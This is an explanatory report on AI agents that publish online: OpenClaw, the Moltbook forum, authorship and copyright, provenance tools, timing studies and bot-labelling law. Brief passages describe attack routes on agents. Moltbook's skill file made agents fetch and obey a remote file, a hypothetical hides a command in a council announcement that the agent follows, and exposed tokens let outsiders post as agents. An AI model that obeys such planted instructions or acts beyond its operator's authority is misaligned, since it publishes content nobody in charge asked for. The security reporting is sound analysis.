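# AI agents as publishers: authorship, accountability and provenance of machine-written web pages

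## How AI agents publish on the web

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task over many steps and can act through tools, such as a web browser or a program that posts to a website. A language model alone only takes in text and returns text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model combined with an execution loop and tools. The loop is ordinary software that passes text to the model, carries out any action specified in the model's reply, adds the result to the text, and repeats until the task is done.

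Since early 2026, agents have posted large numbers of articles, feeds and replies on the web under their own accounts and domains, often without anyone reading the text first. Such a page usually tells readers little about where it came from or whom to contact about an error, because the developer, the operator and the host each hold part of its provenance. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what happened to it afterwards. The developer is the company or group that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and can stop it. The host is the platform, domain registrar or server company through which the page reaches readers.

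### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Much of this posting began with a free program, now called OpenClaw, that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that it had over 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of January. According to its documentation, anyone may install OpenClaw on a laptop or a server, and it links chat apps such as WhatsApp to an agent. The operator supplies an API key, a secret string that lets the software call a company's model and identifies the account to bill. The nonprofit foundation that develops the code is unlikely to know who runs which agent, because by default the program sends back no usage data beyond a version check.

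On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post and people can only read. According to Willison, an operator signed up an agent by sending it a link to a "skill", a plain-text file of instructions. The agent followed the instructions, registered an account and sent back a link, and the operator then claimed the agent with a public tweet. The skill also included an instruction to fetch another file from Moltbook's site about every four hours and follow it. Whoever controlled that file could change what many agents did without asking their operators.

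About a week after its launch, Moltbook listed more than 1.6 million agents, but *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Wiz had found only about 17,000 human owners in the database. One of them, Gal Nagli, had directed a single agent to register a million accounts. Activity is a better measure than registration, and the site was still large by that measure. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents. Observers disagree about how much of this the agents composed unprompted, and Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* warned that it can be impossible to tell for any single post. Meta bought the site in March 2026, a month after OpenAI hired Steinberger, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking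 for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026).

### One article, from instruction to copy

Moltbook is a single platform with its own accounts and rules. An agent with its own website has neither. In an invented example, a hobbyist rents a server, installs agent software on it and pays for access to a commercial model. The hobbyist also registers a domain and builds a plain website with a comment box run by an outside company. One evening the town council votes to raise parking charges. Less than a minute after the council posts the result, the agent publishes a 600-word article about the vote on its site. The article also appears in the site's feed, a machine-readable list of new articles that other programs fetch. The next morning a reader asks in the comments whether the new charges cover the station car park, and the agent answers in one sentence, all without the hobbyist reading the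 article or the comments.

The chain starts weeks earlier, when the hobbyist writes a page of instructions telling the agent to follow the council, report each vote in about 600 words, publish the report and answer readers briefly. The hobbyist also gives the agent the API key, write access to the website and a password for the comment service. Only the hobbyist has the instructions as a document. The registrar, the server company, the comment service and the developer each have some name, email address or payment detail on file for the hobbyist's accounts. How well those details identify a real person depends on how carefully each company checked them.

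Next, something has to start the agent. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five kinds of trigger: a set time, a fixed interval, a calendar rule, the end of a command that the software is watching, and new lines of output from a command that keeps running. In the example, a small script watches the council's results page and prints a line when the page changes, which starts the article. A timer makes the agent look for new comments every half hour. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation sets up one recurring check by itself, usually also every half hour. An agent may propose the time of its own next check, within limits that the operator can set. An article can therefore appear on a day when the hobbyist asked for nothing, and the schedule that explains why it appeared is stored on the rented server.

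The software then sends the instructions and the council's announcement to the developer's computers, and the model returns a draft. Both the company serving the model and the operator can keep a record of this exchange. Chocron and colleagues assume that the company keeps a log of each call for a limited time, with its input, output, time, session and account, but what a given company stores, and for how long, depends on its own policies. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes a database on the operator's machine that stores the conversation and every tool call, and the program only adds to it. Separate log files can note the machine, agent, session and channel for each event. The operator's records are the richest in the whole chain but also the easiest to lose, since the hobbyist can delete the database or cancel the server. If the hobbyist had chosen a local model, which OpenClaw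 also supports, no developer would have a log.

Drafting changes nothing on the web until the model's output requests a tool. To publish the article, the agent runs a command that saves the text in the website's folder and adds an entry to the feed. To post the reply, it sends a message to the comment service using its password. Agents on Moltbook posted in much the same way, through short commands to the site's interface. The comment service can log the message's time, account and network address. Only text passes between the developer and the rented server, so the model can't be observed from the comment service, nor the comment service by the developer.

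From then on, the server delivers the article to anyone who requests it and logs their addresses. Some requests come from crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. Search companies use them to build their indexes, and model developers use them to gather training text. If the hobbyist corrects a wrong figure on Wednesday, a copy crawled on Tuesday will still contain the error. The copy may also lack the date, the site's name and any notice about how the text was produced. Copying on a large scale takes little effort. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, collected 370,737 Moltbook posts, 51.7% of everything on the site in its first twelve days, and released them as a public dataset.

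Chocron and colleagues call the resulting problem an attribution gap. The site where an agent acts has records of posts and traffic, the company that serves the model has records of sessions and accounts, and neither can match the two on its own. The researchers cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had detected and contained an automated attack, and OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in one of its own tests, but the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. The paper acknowledges that platform records, payment trails and legal process can solve such cases. But each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, and agents can cause incidents much faster than those investigations can be completed.

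Part of the problem predates agents. Login and logging systems assume an identifiable human behind each action, as workshop participants noted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025). Delegation between agents makes the problem worse. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes one agent passing a task to a second, which uses somebody else's skill to call an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not the agent that began the task. If the hobbyist's agent delegated commenting to a helper agent with its own account, the comment service would have a record only of the helper.

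### Metadata, hashes, signatures and certificates

Most proposals for closing this gap attach some record to the page or to the agent, and they rely on a few basic tools.

Metadata is information about a file, such as its author, its date and the name of the program that made it. The agent's article might carry "Author: Town Desk" in its code. Anyone who can edit the file can change that line, and someone who copies the visible text into an email doesn't copy the line with it.

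A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and designers choose the formula so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Suppose the hobbyist's site sends the article's hash to an independent archive on Tuesday night. A reader who computes the hash again in March and compares it with the archived one can tell whether the article has changed, but not who wrote it.

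A digital signature also links the article to a keyholder. Software generates two matching numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner gives out. To sign the article, a program computes its hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text and the key. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly these words. In the example, that could be the agent, but the key is stored on the rented server, so the hobbyist or an intruder could also use it.

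A public key is just a number, so readers also need evidence linking it to somebody. A certificate provides this in a statement, signed by a third party, that the key belongs to a certain person, company or domain. The common certificate behind a secure web address shows only that its holder controls the domain, so the agent's site can have one without anybody checking the hobbyist's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity system in China in which an agent can sign its actions and a credential ties the agent's public key to a person. According to the paper, investigators still have to use conventional evidence to trace whatever an agent does outside the signed or verified channels.

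### The questions that a byline answers together

When a newspaper prints a reporter's name over an article, readers take a good deal for granted. The reporter wrote the words and filed them, on the paper's assignment; an editor read them; the paper stands behind them. With agents these things come apart. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, asks of every action who requested it, which agent planned it, which one executed it, with what tool, and under whose authority. For a published page, the useful questions are these:

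- What produced the words: a person, a model, or some mixture?
- Who is their author, the one to credit with the content?
- Which account posted them, and which agent or person was using it?
- On whose authority did the post go out?
- Who reviewed the text first?
- Who answers for it if it is false or does harm?

Evidence that answers one question about a page's origin often leaves others open. If the developer searches its logs and finds the parking article word for word, it knows that its model produced the text in a session belonging to a known account. But the log does not show who put the text on the website, or whether the model composed the article from a one-line brief or tidied up a draft that the hobbyist had pasted in. Similarly, if a friend has the hobbyist's handwritten draft, identical to the article, that is good evidence that the hobbyist wrote it, but it does not show whether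 the hobbyist, the agent or a thief posted it.

Even an agent's complete public behaviour may not show whether it chose its subject or followed orders. Zerhoudi and colleagues conjecture that, for any single post an agent wrote on its own initiative, an operator could have given a private instruction that led to the same text at the same time in the same place. They allow a partial exception for an agent that reacts to an unforeseen event faster than a person could write and send an instruction. The parking article, published within a minute, would count as such a case. The hobbyist is therefore unlikely to have dictated it after the vote, but could have given a standing order weeks before to attack every rise in charges.

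Account records are stronger evidence, but they identify only the account. The comment service can establish that the agent's account sent the one-sentence reply at 7.42, but not whether the agent wrote it or the hobbyist did using the same password. Similarly, Nagli found no way to verify whether a post on Moltbook came from an agent or from a person posing as one.

An agent's authority to publish a page can be clear even when it is unclear who or what wrote the words. The hobbyist's instructions plainly cover reports on council votes, no matter which model or person drafted them. It is less clear whether "answer readers briefly" also covers a definite statement about who must pay at the station. An agent can also exceed its authority even when the account records are correct. If someone had hidden a command in the council's announcement and the agent had followed it, the right model would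 have used the right account to publish something that nobody in charge had asked for.

If the software had held the article until the hobbyist pressed "approve", a log entry would record the approval, but not how closely the hobbyist read the draft or where it came from. A rule can settle in advance who is responsible, even if everything else is unknown. Digital Today reported that Moltbook revised its terms a few days after Meta bought it, and that users now bear full responsibility for what their agents do there. The hobbyist's website has no such terms, so a reader who parks at the station and gets a fine would have to start with the domain name to find out who is responsible.

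## Authorship: agent, operator or developer

The "author" of a page can mean at least three things. The source of the words is whoever or whatever chose the wording. The credited author is the person, organisation or system named in the byline. The legal author is the person copyright law treats as the creator of the work, who normally owns the copyright at first. A novelist who self-publishes is usually all three.

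Long before language models existed, the writer of a text and its credited author could be different people. The blog garethsprice recounts that the ghostwriter J.R. Moehringer wrote every word of Andre Agassi's memoir *Open* and turned down a co-author credit, and nobody in publishing calls Agassi a fraud. When an agent writes a page, the credited author can be even further removed from the text. The operator whose name is on the page may never have read it, and the system that chose the words can't hold copyright.

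### Copyright law and the human author

The leading American case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with a machine as its only author, and the US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. It read the Copyright Act as requiring a human author, partly because the act is written for authors who can own property, have heirs and die. The court did not decide whether Thaler could have claimed authorship because he made and used the machine, since he had given up that argument.

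In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office considered the more common situation of a person prompting a model. It concluded that a prompt alone does not give the user enough control over the output to be its author. A person can still hold copyright in their own text where it remains recognisable in the output, in a creative arrangement of generated material, and in creative changes to that material. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026), So Yeon Kim describes human authorship as a longstanding premise of US law that generative AI unsettles. Kim defends a human-centred account of authorship, drawing on John Locke and on moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection with a work.

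If the parking article has no legal author, anyone may copy it without asking. The hobbyist could still be liable for its content, since liability for harm does not depend on owning the copyright.

### Four hard cases

If the hobbyist's whole instruction had been "Report each council vote", the model would have chosen the opening, the order and all 600 words, making the agent the source of the text. The byline could technically be either "Town Desk" or the hobbyist's own name. In the Copyright Office's view, neither the hobbyist nor the agent would be the text's legal author.

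That answer gets weaker as the instructions get longer. On Moltbook, operators write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk*, a 2026 security study of the site, concludes that an agent works "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". Such a file gives the operator a good claim to have created the persona and its standing opinions, but it contains few of the sentences the agent will later post.

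Translation divides the work between person and model differently. If the hobbyist writes an essay in Portuguese and the agent publishes it in English, the model has chosen every English word, but the argument, the examples and their order are the hobbyist's. Readers know this arrangement from translated books, which credit the original writer first. The hobbyist can honestly sign the English version, ideally with a note about the translation, and keeps copyright in whatever expression carries over from the essay. A letter in Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026) is a similar case in one language. Its writer dictated the ideas aloud and had an AI assemble them into prose, describing the split as "It provided the form; I provided the soul." The letter opens by confessing that an AI wrote it.

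Editing an agent's draft can mean changing forty words out of six hundred or rebuilding the whole argument, and only a comparison with the draft would show how much the person did. Copyright could cover the person's creative changes, but the untouched sentences would have no owner. An editor who reviews a draft carefully and changes nothing has no claim to the wording, but has done the kind of review that matters for editorial responsibility in EU law.

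Suppose a second agent picks up the parking article from the feed, rewords it and publishes it on another site. The second agent is the source of the new wording, but every fact came from the first, including any wrong figure. A reader who treats the two pages as independent reports would count one mistake twice. If nobody owns the first article, the second operator needs no copyright permission from the hobbyist, and crediting the hobbyist's site is a courtesy.

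The developer has the weakest claim to authorship in all four cases. Its training shaped the model's phrasing, but nobody at the company chose the subject, saw the article or decided to publish it.

### Posting times as evidence

These cases depend on somebody knowing who did what. On Moltbook, outsiders could see only texts, times and accounts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to infer from the times whether a person had prompted an agent to post. The paper's first version, dated 7 February, covered 91,792 posts from 22,020 agents. Li reasoned that an agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, and that a person prompting it in between would make them less even.

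The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. For intervals of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes, the mean is 30 and the differences from it are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The squares of these differences average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71 minutes. Dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of about 0.02. Intervals of 2, 5, 90 and 23 minutes have the same mean, but their standard deviation is nearly 36 minutes and their coefficient is about 1.2.

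Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only 7,807 agents had the three posts the calculation needs. Of these, 26.5% were below 0.5, 36.8% were above 1.0, and the rest were in between.

Li then looked for other signs of human involvement. The share of agents whose owners had Twitter accounts with no followers rose from 18.3% in the group with the most regular timing to 28.5% in the most irregular group. Between the same two groups, a score for promotional, task-like or forced-sounding text, which Li computed with the help of a language model, rose from 0.057 to 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both trends were statistically significant but small, and the timing groups accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the text score.

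Five days later Li issued a revision that covered 226,938 posts from fourteen days and raised the minimum to five posts per agent. The autonomous share dropped to 15.3% and the human-influenced share rose to 54.8%. More importantly, the supporting evidence no longer held, as neither the text markers nor the owners' profiles were significantly associated with timing. The text results of the two versions are not quite comparable, because Li had no model-based scoring for the larger dataset and used simple pattern matching instead.

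That left an outage as the main support. Moltbook went offline after a security breach, and when it returned on 3 February operators had to renew their agents' credentials. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents posting were irregular ones, against 36.9% overall, and Li took this to confirm that human-operated agents had come back first. There are several problems with this:

- The 36.9% matches the first version of the study. In the revised data, irregular agents were already 54.8% of the total.
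- Elsewhere in the revision, Li explains a jump in regular agents between 3 and 6 February by saying that timer-driven agents resumed before human operators did, which is the opposite order.
- The outage itself distorts the measure. Ten intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours give a coefficient of about 1.5, so a perfectly regular agent that posted before and after the outage would count as human-influenced. Li describes no correction for this.
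- Li puts the outage at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart.

Irregular timing can also have mechanical causes. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists mentions by other users, retries after a rate limit, a laptop shutting down and an operator running out of tokens. An agent may also check the site without posting. If it checks at perfectly even intervals and posts at a random half of its checks, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts will be about 0.7. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its checks for the coefficient to fall below 0.5. One agent quoted in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) described its posting as "not on a schedule", although an agent's description of its own habits is weak evidence.

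Other timing studies reached quite different results. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) combined four timing signs and flagged only 942 of 10,659 agents, or 8.8%, as possibly under human control. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted agents by signals such as reputation, a verified email address and a linked owner, and found that low-scoring agents posted more evenly than high-scoring ones. This is hard to reconcile with Li's early finding that agents with throwaway owner accounts tended to post irregularly.

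The method can also mistake a human's posts for an agent's, since a person can write a week of posts and have a script release one every half hour. Li concedes that operators could imitate a timer. The clearest human operation in the study was also very mechanical. Four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in the first dataset, nearly all on one day, and when two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to a script run by one person, but notes in the revision that the comments were more varied than one would expect from a single operator.

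Even if a timer did start the run, the subject may still come from the operator's standing instructions. Cobus Greyling of the company Kore.ai, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), goes further, saying that "humans are involved at every step of the process". By that standard, none of the agents Li calls autonomous would qualify.

Li's best-known conclusion is that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as the claims of machine consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. Li searched for the first post on each of six viral themes and found that none came from a clearly regular agent. But only four of the six first posters could be classified by timing. Since 15.3% of classifiable agents were regular, four picked at random would include no regular one about half the time. The test therefore adds little support for Li's conclusion about the viral posts,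 though it may well be right.

The most solid result concerns the phrase "my human". Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today", so Li classed the theme as platform-suggested. Part of the wording came from the host, but discussions of authorship usually consider only the agent and the operator.

### Copied messages and open accounts

Many accounts on Moltbook posted text they had not composed. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from the site's first three and a half days and found, by hashing every message, that 34.1% were exact duplicates. The most common template appeared 2,623 times, and the next was an advertisement for a cryptocurrency. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts listed for those seven total about 9,600, or 7.5%.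 Either way, the agents were copying these texts word for word, so a reader can learn almost nothing about who composed them from the accounts that posted them.

There was also little conversation. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. The pattern held as the site grew. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 11.25 million comments, of which 93.4% responded to a post rather than to another comment. Comments often had little to do with the post above them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found only a 3.2% overlap in vocabulary between posts and direct comments. A reply under an agent's name is therefore poor evidence that the agent, or anyone else, had considered what it was replying to.

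For a time, even the account names on Moltbook were unreliable. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser included a key to its database, and Moltbook had not set the rules that should limit what such a key can do. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the company's researchers found the key within minutes. It gave access to the login tokens of about 1.5 million agents, enough to post as any of them. 404 Media also reported that anyone could take over the site's agents. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, and Nagli confirmed this by changing a live post after Moltbook had made its first repairs.

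Moltbook closed the last security gap at about 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz describes no case of impersonation. But all of Holtz's data and the four viral first posts that Li could classify date from before that repair, so it is uncertain whether the account's owner, its agent or someone else wrote those posts.

### Who gets the credit

Credit has become a practical question in science because models now do work that would earn a person authorship. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. An acknowledgement lets mathematicians report where an idea came from without naming a model as an author.

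Developers disagree about the byline. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author of mathematics papers, while OpenAI signs as a company. Both companies were running their own models, so each was both developer and operator. OpenAI's practice therefore gives it no claim to the parking article, which a stranger's agent wrote with a rented model. Anthropic has also set up a newsletter with Claude Opus 3, a retired model, openly named as its author. That byline shows readers where the words came from, but they would still have to take any complaint to Anthropic.

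In February 2026, four theoretical physicists who had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively added Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author "on behalf of" the model, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?* The byline therefore credits a person for the model's contribution.

The International Mathematical Union endorses the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, which, according to Quanta, reserves credit for humans. The declaration lists among the field's values that specific authors take credit for their results and "assume responsibility for their correctness". In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would rather loosen the whole system of credit. They expect AI to push mathematicians away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and want the profession to value understanding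 and judgment more.

### Must an author be able to answer for the work?

The Leiden wording points to a general argument against agents as authors, which goes roughly like this:

1. The author of a text is the one who takes credit for it and responsibility for its content.
2. Taking responsibility requires being able to answer for the text: to explain and defend it, to correct it, and to bear the consequences if it is wrong.
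3. An agent cannot do all of these things.
4. So an agent is not an author.

Bjerre (2026) defends the first premise in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*. Denmark's culture minister had concluded that the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg, who used AI while writing an autobiography, had not written the book. Bjerre thinks this wrongly treats authorship as a fixed quantity, so that a person has less of it whenever a machine does more. Bjerre argues that the author is the person who can answer for a text, even if much of it came from elsewhere.

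The premise that an author must be able to answer for a text fits ghostwriting only if "author" means the credited author. Agassi can answer for *Open*, but Moehringer wrote it. Dead authors can't answer for anything, yet they remain authors. A defender can reply that they could answer when they published, and that an anonymous pamphleteer is also able to answer but unwilling. Another objection is that the individual author was always a fiction. stunlaw's *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) raises the possibility that academic writing has always been assembled from other people's material, and that language models only make this more visible. If so, being the sole source of a text was never a good test of authorship, but someone can still answer for a text assembled from borrowed parts.

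The second premise causes more difficulty because it combines several abilities, and if an author needs all of them, the parking article has no author. The agent can answer a reader's question at 7.42 and correct a figure on Wednesday, but it can't pay damages. The hobbyist can pay damages but hasn't read the article, so can't explain why it includes a particular claim.

Some philosophers accept that result. In an interview with Miller (2026), *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, Nyholm argues that a person's claim to authorship weakens as the AI does more of the work. He also thinks it makes little sense to call the AI an author, so some texts will have none. Bjerre and Nyholm would probably agree about the hobbyist, who neither wrote nor read the article. They would disagree about someone who gives a one-line instruction and then checks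 every figure and sentence in the result. That person has a weak claim under Nyholm's test, because the AI did nearly all the writing, but a strong one under Bjerre's, because the person understands the text and can defend it.

Whether the third premise holds depends partly on how people set agents up. *Form Without Function* found that 91.4% of the agents that posted on Moltbook never commented in their own threads. That reflects their habits and instructions, and an operator could easily tell an agent to answer every challenge. The agent might explain its text well, though it could also make up reasons that had no part in producing it. Making an agent bear consequences is harder. Someone could give it a lasting identity, a public reputation and a deposit to pay for its errors, but whoever supplies the deposit bears the loss. A damaged reputation may also matter very little as long as the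 operator can delete the agent and start another under a new name.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the operator is the author. That conclusion also requires the premise that every text has an author, which Nyholm rejects. The hobbyist can be held responsible for the parking article without that premise, since publishers have long been held responsible for books that other people wrote.

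## Bot labels before language-model agents

Programs that post or reply automatically, usually called bots, were answering email and editing encyclopedias long before language models could write an article. From the early 2000s, engineers, volunteer communities, social networks and the state of California wrote rules for labelling them. The rules differ in what the label must include, who reads it and what happens when it is missing.

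### Automatic email

If two people have both switched on automatic replies, a single message between them can start a loop in which each program keeps answering the other until somebody stops it. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) set out a technical standard to prevent this. The standard uses a line called Auto-Submitted in the message's header, the block of delivery information above the text. The value "auto-generated" marks a message that a program sends on its own, such as a nightly report, and "auto-replied" marks a direct answer to another message. A person's message doesn't need the line, though it may carry the value "no".

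If the line has any value other than "no", a program should not reply automatically, so the first holiday notice gets no reply and the loop never starts. Moore also recommends waiting a week before sending the same person the same notice again, because some programs will not set the line. A service that replies automatically should use a sender address that reaches the person who maintains it, so that anyone who gets a wrong answer can ask for a correction.

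No authority checks whether owners follow the standard. They follow it mostly because a mail loop fills their own mailboxes too. Spammers have no such reason to cooperate, and Moore concedes that the measures cannot stop deliberate attacks because email addresses are easy to forge.

If the hobbyist's agent emailed its parking article to subscribers, the message should be labeled "auto-generated". The comment box has no equivalent label, so two agents instructed to answer every comment could keep replying to each other indefinitely.

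### Approved bots on Wikipedia

Under the English Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, a bot must be harmless and useful, have approval, use its own account and have a responsible operator. The policy covers both fully automatic programs and scripts that help a human editor work faster. Before starting, a bot's owner describes the task in a public request. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, usually asks for a short trial before deciding.

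An approved account receives a "bot" flag in the site's software. By default, the flag hides the account's edits from the list of recent changes that volunteers watch, so volunteers can concentrate on other edits and the account's owner can make thousands of small corrections without annoying anyone.

According to Wikipedia's glossary of bot terms, the account should also show who operates it. On Wikimedia Commons, the sister site for images and other media, the operator remains responsible for everything the bot contributes, has to repair any damage promptly and must be available for questions. Operators need to give only a username, so they can stay anonymous as long as other editors can reach them. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or runs without approval.

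### Labels on social networks

Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers, lets users mark an account as automated by ticking a box in their profile settings. This puts a badge on the profile and changes the account's actor type in ActivityPub, the standard the servers use to exchange posts. Mastodon normally sends the type "Person" for a user's account but sends "Service" if the user has ticked the box, so software on other servers can show the badge too.

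Someone who ticks the box does not have to say who runs the bot or what it does, and nobody checks whether the label is accurate. Each server's administrators handle enforcement, and they can suspend an account or cut off contact with a whole server that tolerates abuse.

Twitter, now X, first set rules for the developers who used its programming interface. In 2018 it banned them from automatically posting the same message from many accounts, and in 2020 it asked bot owners to state in the profile that the account was a bot and who was behind it. In 2022 it introduced a label that reads "Automated by", followed by the username of the account that manages the bot. The owner gets the label by logging in to the managing account and linking the two. The label gives readers somebody to contact, although the managing account may be pseudonymous.

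A bot label helps the owner of an earthquake-alert account because readers then understand why it posts at all hours. Someone running a hundred accounts that pose as voters will leave the label off, so Twitter had to find those accounts before it could suspend them.

### California's BOT Act

California passed a law aimed at people who hide their bots. The legislature adopted SB 1001, usually called the BOT Act, in 2018, after Russian-run accounts had tried to influence the 2016 presidential election, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Using one is unlawful if all of these conditions hold:

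- The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
- Whoever uses it intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.

A user who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. The act therefore bans a certain kind of deception and treats the label as a defence. Summaries often make it sound broader. The National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026), for example, describes it as requiring disclosure from any bot that communicates with a person in California.

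The parking article falls outside the act because it sells nothing and does not concern an election. The agent would come closer to being covered if it posed as a resident in the comments before a local election and urged people to vote the council out. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that the hobbyist meant readers to think the agent was a person, and someone who wrote "answer readers briefly" and never thought about a label probably did not intend that. If the hobbyist shared the account with the agent and wrote a third of the comments, it would also be hard to argue that substantially all of them came from a machine.

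The act imposes no duty on the service providers of online platforms. It defines an online platform as a public site or app with at least ten million American visitors or users a month for most of the past year. This threshold matters only to the exemption. The ban covers any public website, so using a bot on a small town's forum can violate it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, an essay from 2019, mistakenly praises the act for targeting only large platforms.

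More than seven years after the act took effect, there seems to be no reported enforcement action. ABTL (2019), a trial lawyers' newsletter, pointed out that the act does not state who may enforce it or what a victim could recover. The law firm Perkins Coie concluded that private individuals can't sue under it, but that California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general unfair competition law. Perkins Coie also mentions a $56 million settlement by the diet app Noom, whose customers alleged that its supposedly human coaches were bots. That was a private suit, mainly about automatic renewals, so it doesn't show that the state enforces the act.

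In 2025 legislators tried to remove most of the act's limits with a bill, AB 410. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) describes an amended version covering any bot that communicates autonomously and could be mistaken for a human by a reasonable person. Anyone using such a bot would have to make sure that it disclosed what it was in its first message and answered truthfully when asked. Public prosecutors could seek $1,000 per violation. Under this version, the agent's one-sentence reply about the station car park would need a label, even though it sold nothing. A reply that the hobbyist had read and approved probably would not, because the amendments were meant to exempt bots under human oversight.

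The California Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the bill as not enacted in April 2026. Meanwhile, at least six US states enacted chatbot laws in 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). One of them, a California law on companion chatbots, lets private individuals sue. The EU AI Act also has disclosure duties that do not depend on an intent to deceive.

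### The case against compulsory labels

Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that compulsory bot labels can conflict with the First Amendment, even though a label neither bans a message nor names its author. The amendment protects free speech in the United States and also limits the government's power to make people say things. Courts generally ask whether such a law serves a significant public interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

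A law covering every bot has trouble passing that test. Preventing fraud may justify labeling sales bots, and preventing election interference may justify labeling campaign bots. Neither reason justifies labeling @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posted surreal story ideas and left readers wondering whether a person was behind it. Restricting the law to sales and elections solves this problem, but the law then singles out certain subjects, so it loses the more lenient treatment that courts give to neutral rules about the manner of speech, such as volume limits at concerts. Lamo and Calo still think the narrow approach is wiser.

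They also doubt that labels prevent the harm. Bots do much of their damage in bulk, by inflating a politician's follower count or flooding a discussion, and thousands of labelled bots can do that too. Labels would also make all bot speech easy to identify, so a platform could block all of it, as could a foreign government that disliked what some bots were posting.

The most serious worry is that bot-labelling laws could push anonymous human critics to identify themselves. Lamo and Calo imagine an anonymous Twitter account that keeps posting the same criticism of a local politician. The politician reports it as an unlabelled election bot, and a prosecutor investigates. If the account's owner is human, the obvious way to prove it is to give up their anonymity. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous critics before. In 1960 it struck down a local rule requiring names and addresses on handbills,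 and in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law requiring them on campaign literature.

An early version of the BOT Act would have made this problem worse. According to a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, platforms would have had to accept reports of suspected bots and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each account. A platform facing legal penalties finds it safer to remove an account than to investigate, so anyone could have used false reports to silence an opponent. Legislators dropped that requirement, and the essay recommends the final act as a possible model for other states.

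Some replies to Lamo and Calo concern how the law is drafted. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, accepted that versions of the California bill had constitutional flaws but thought specific revisions would fix them. Weaver rejected the view that any regulation of bot speech must fail because humans program the bots. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, suggests broadening the act's commercial provision so that it no longer appears to target political speech.

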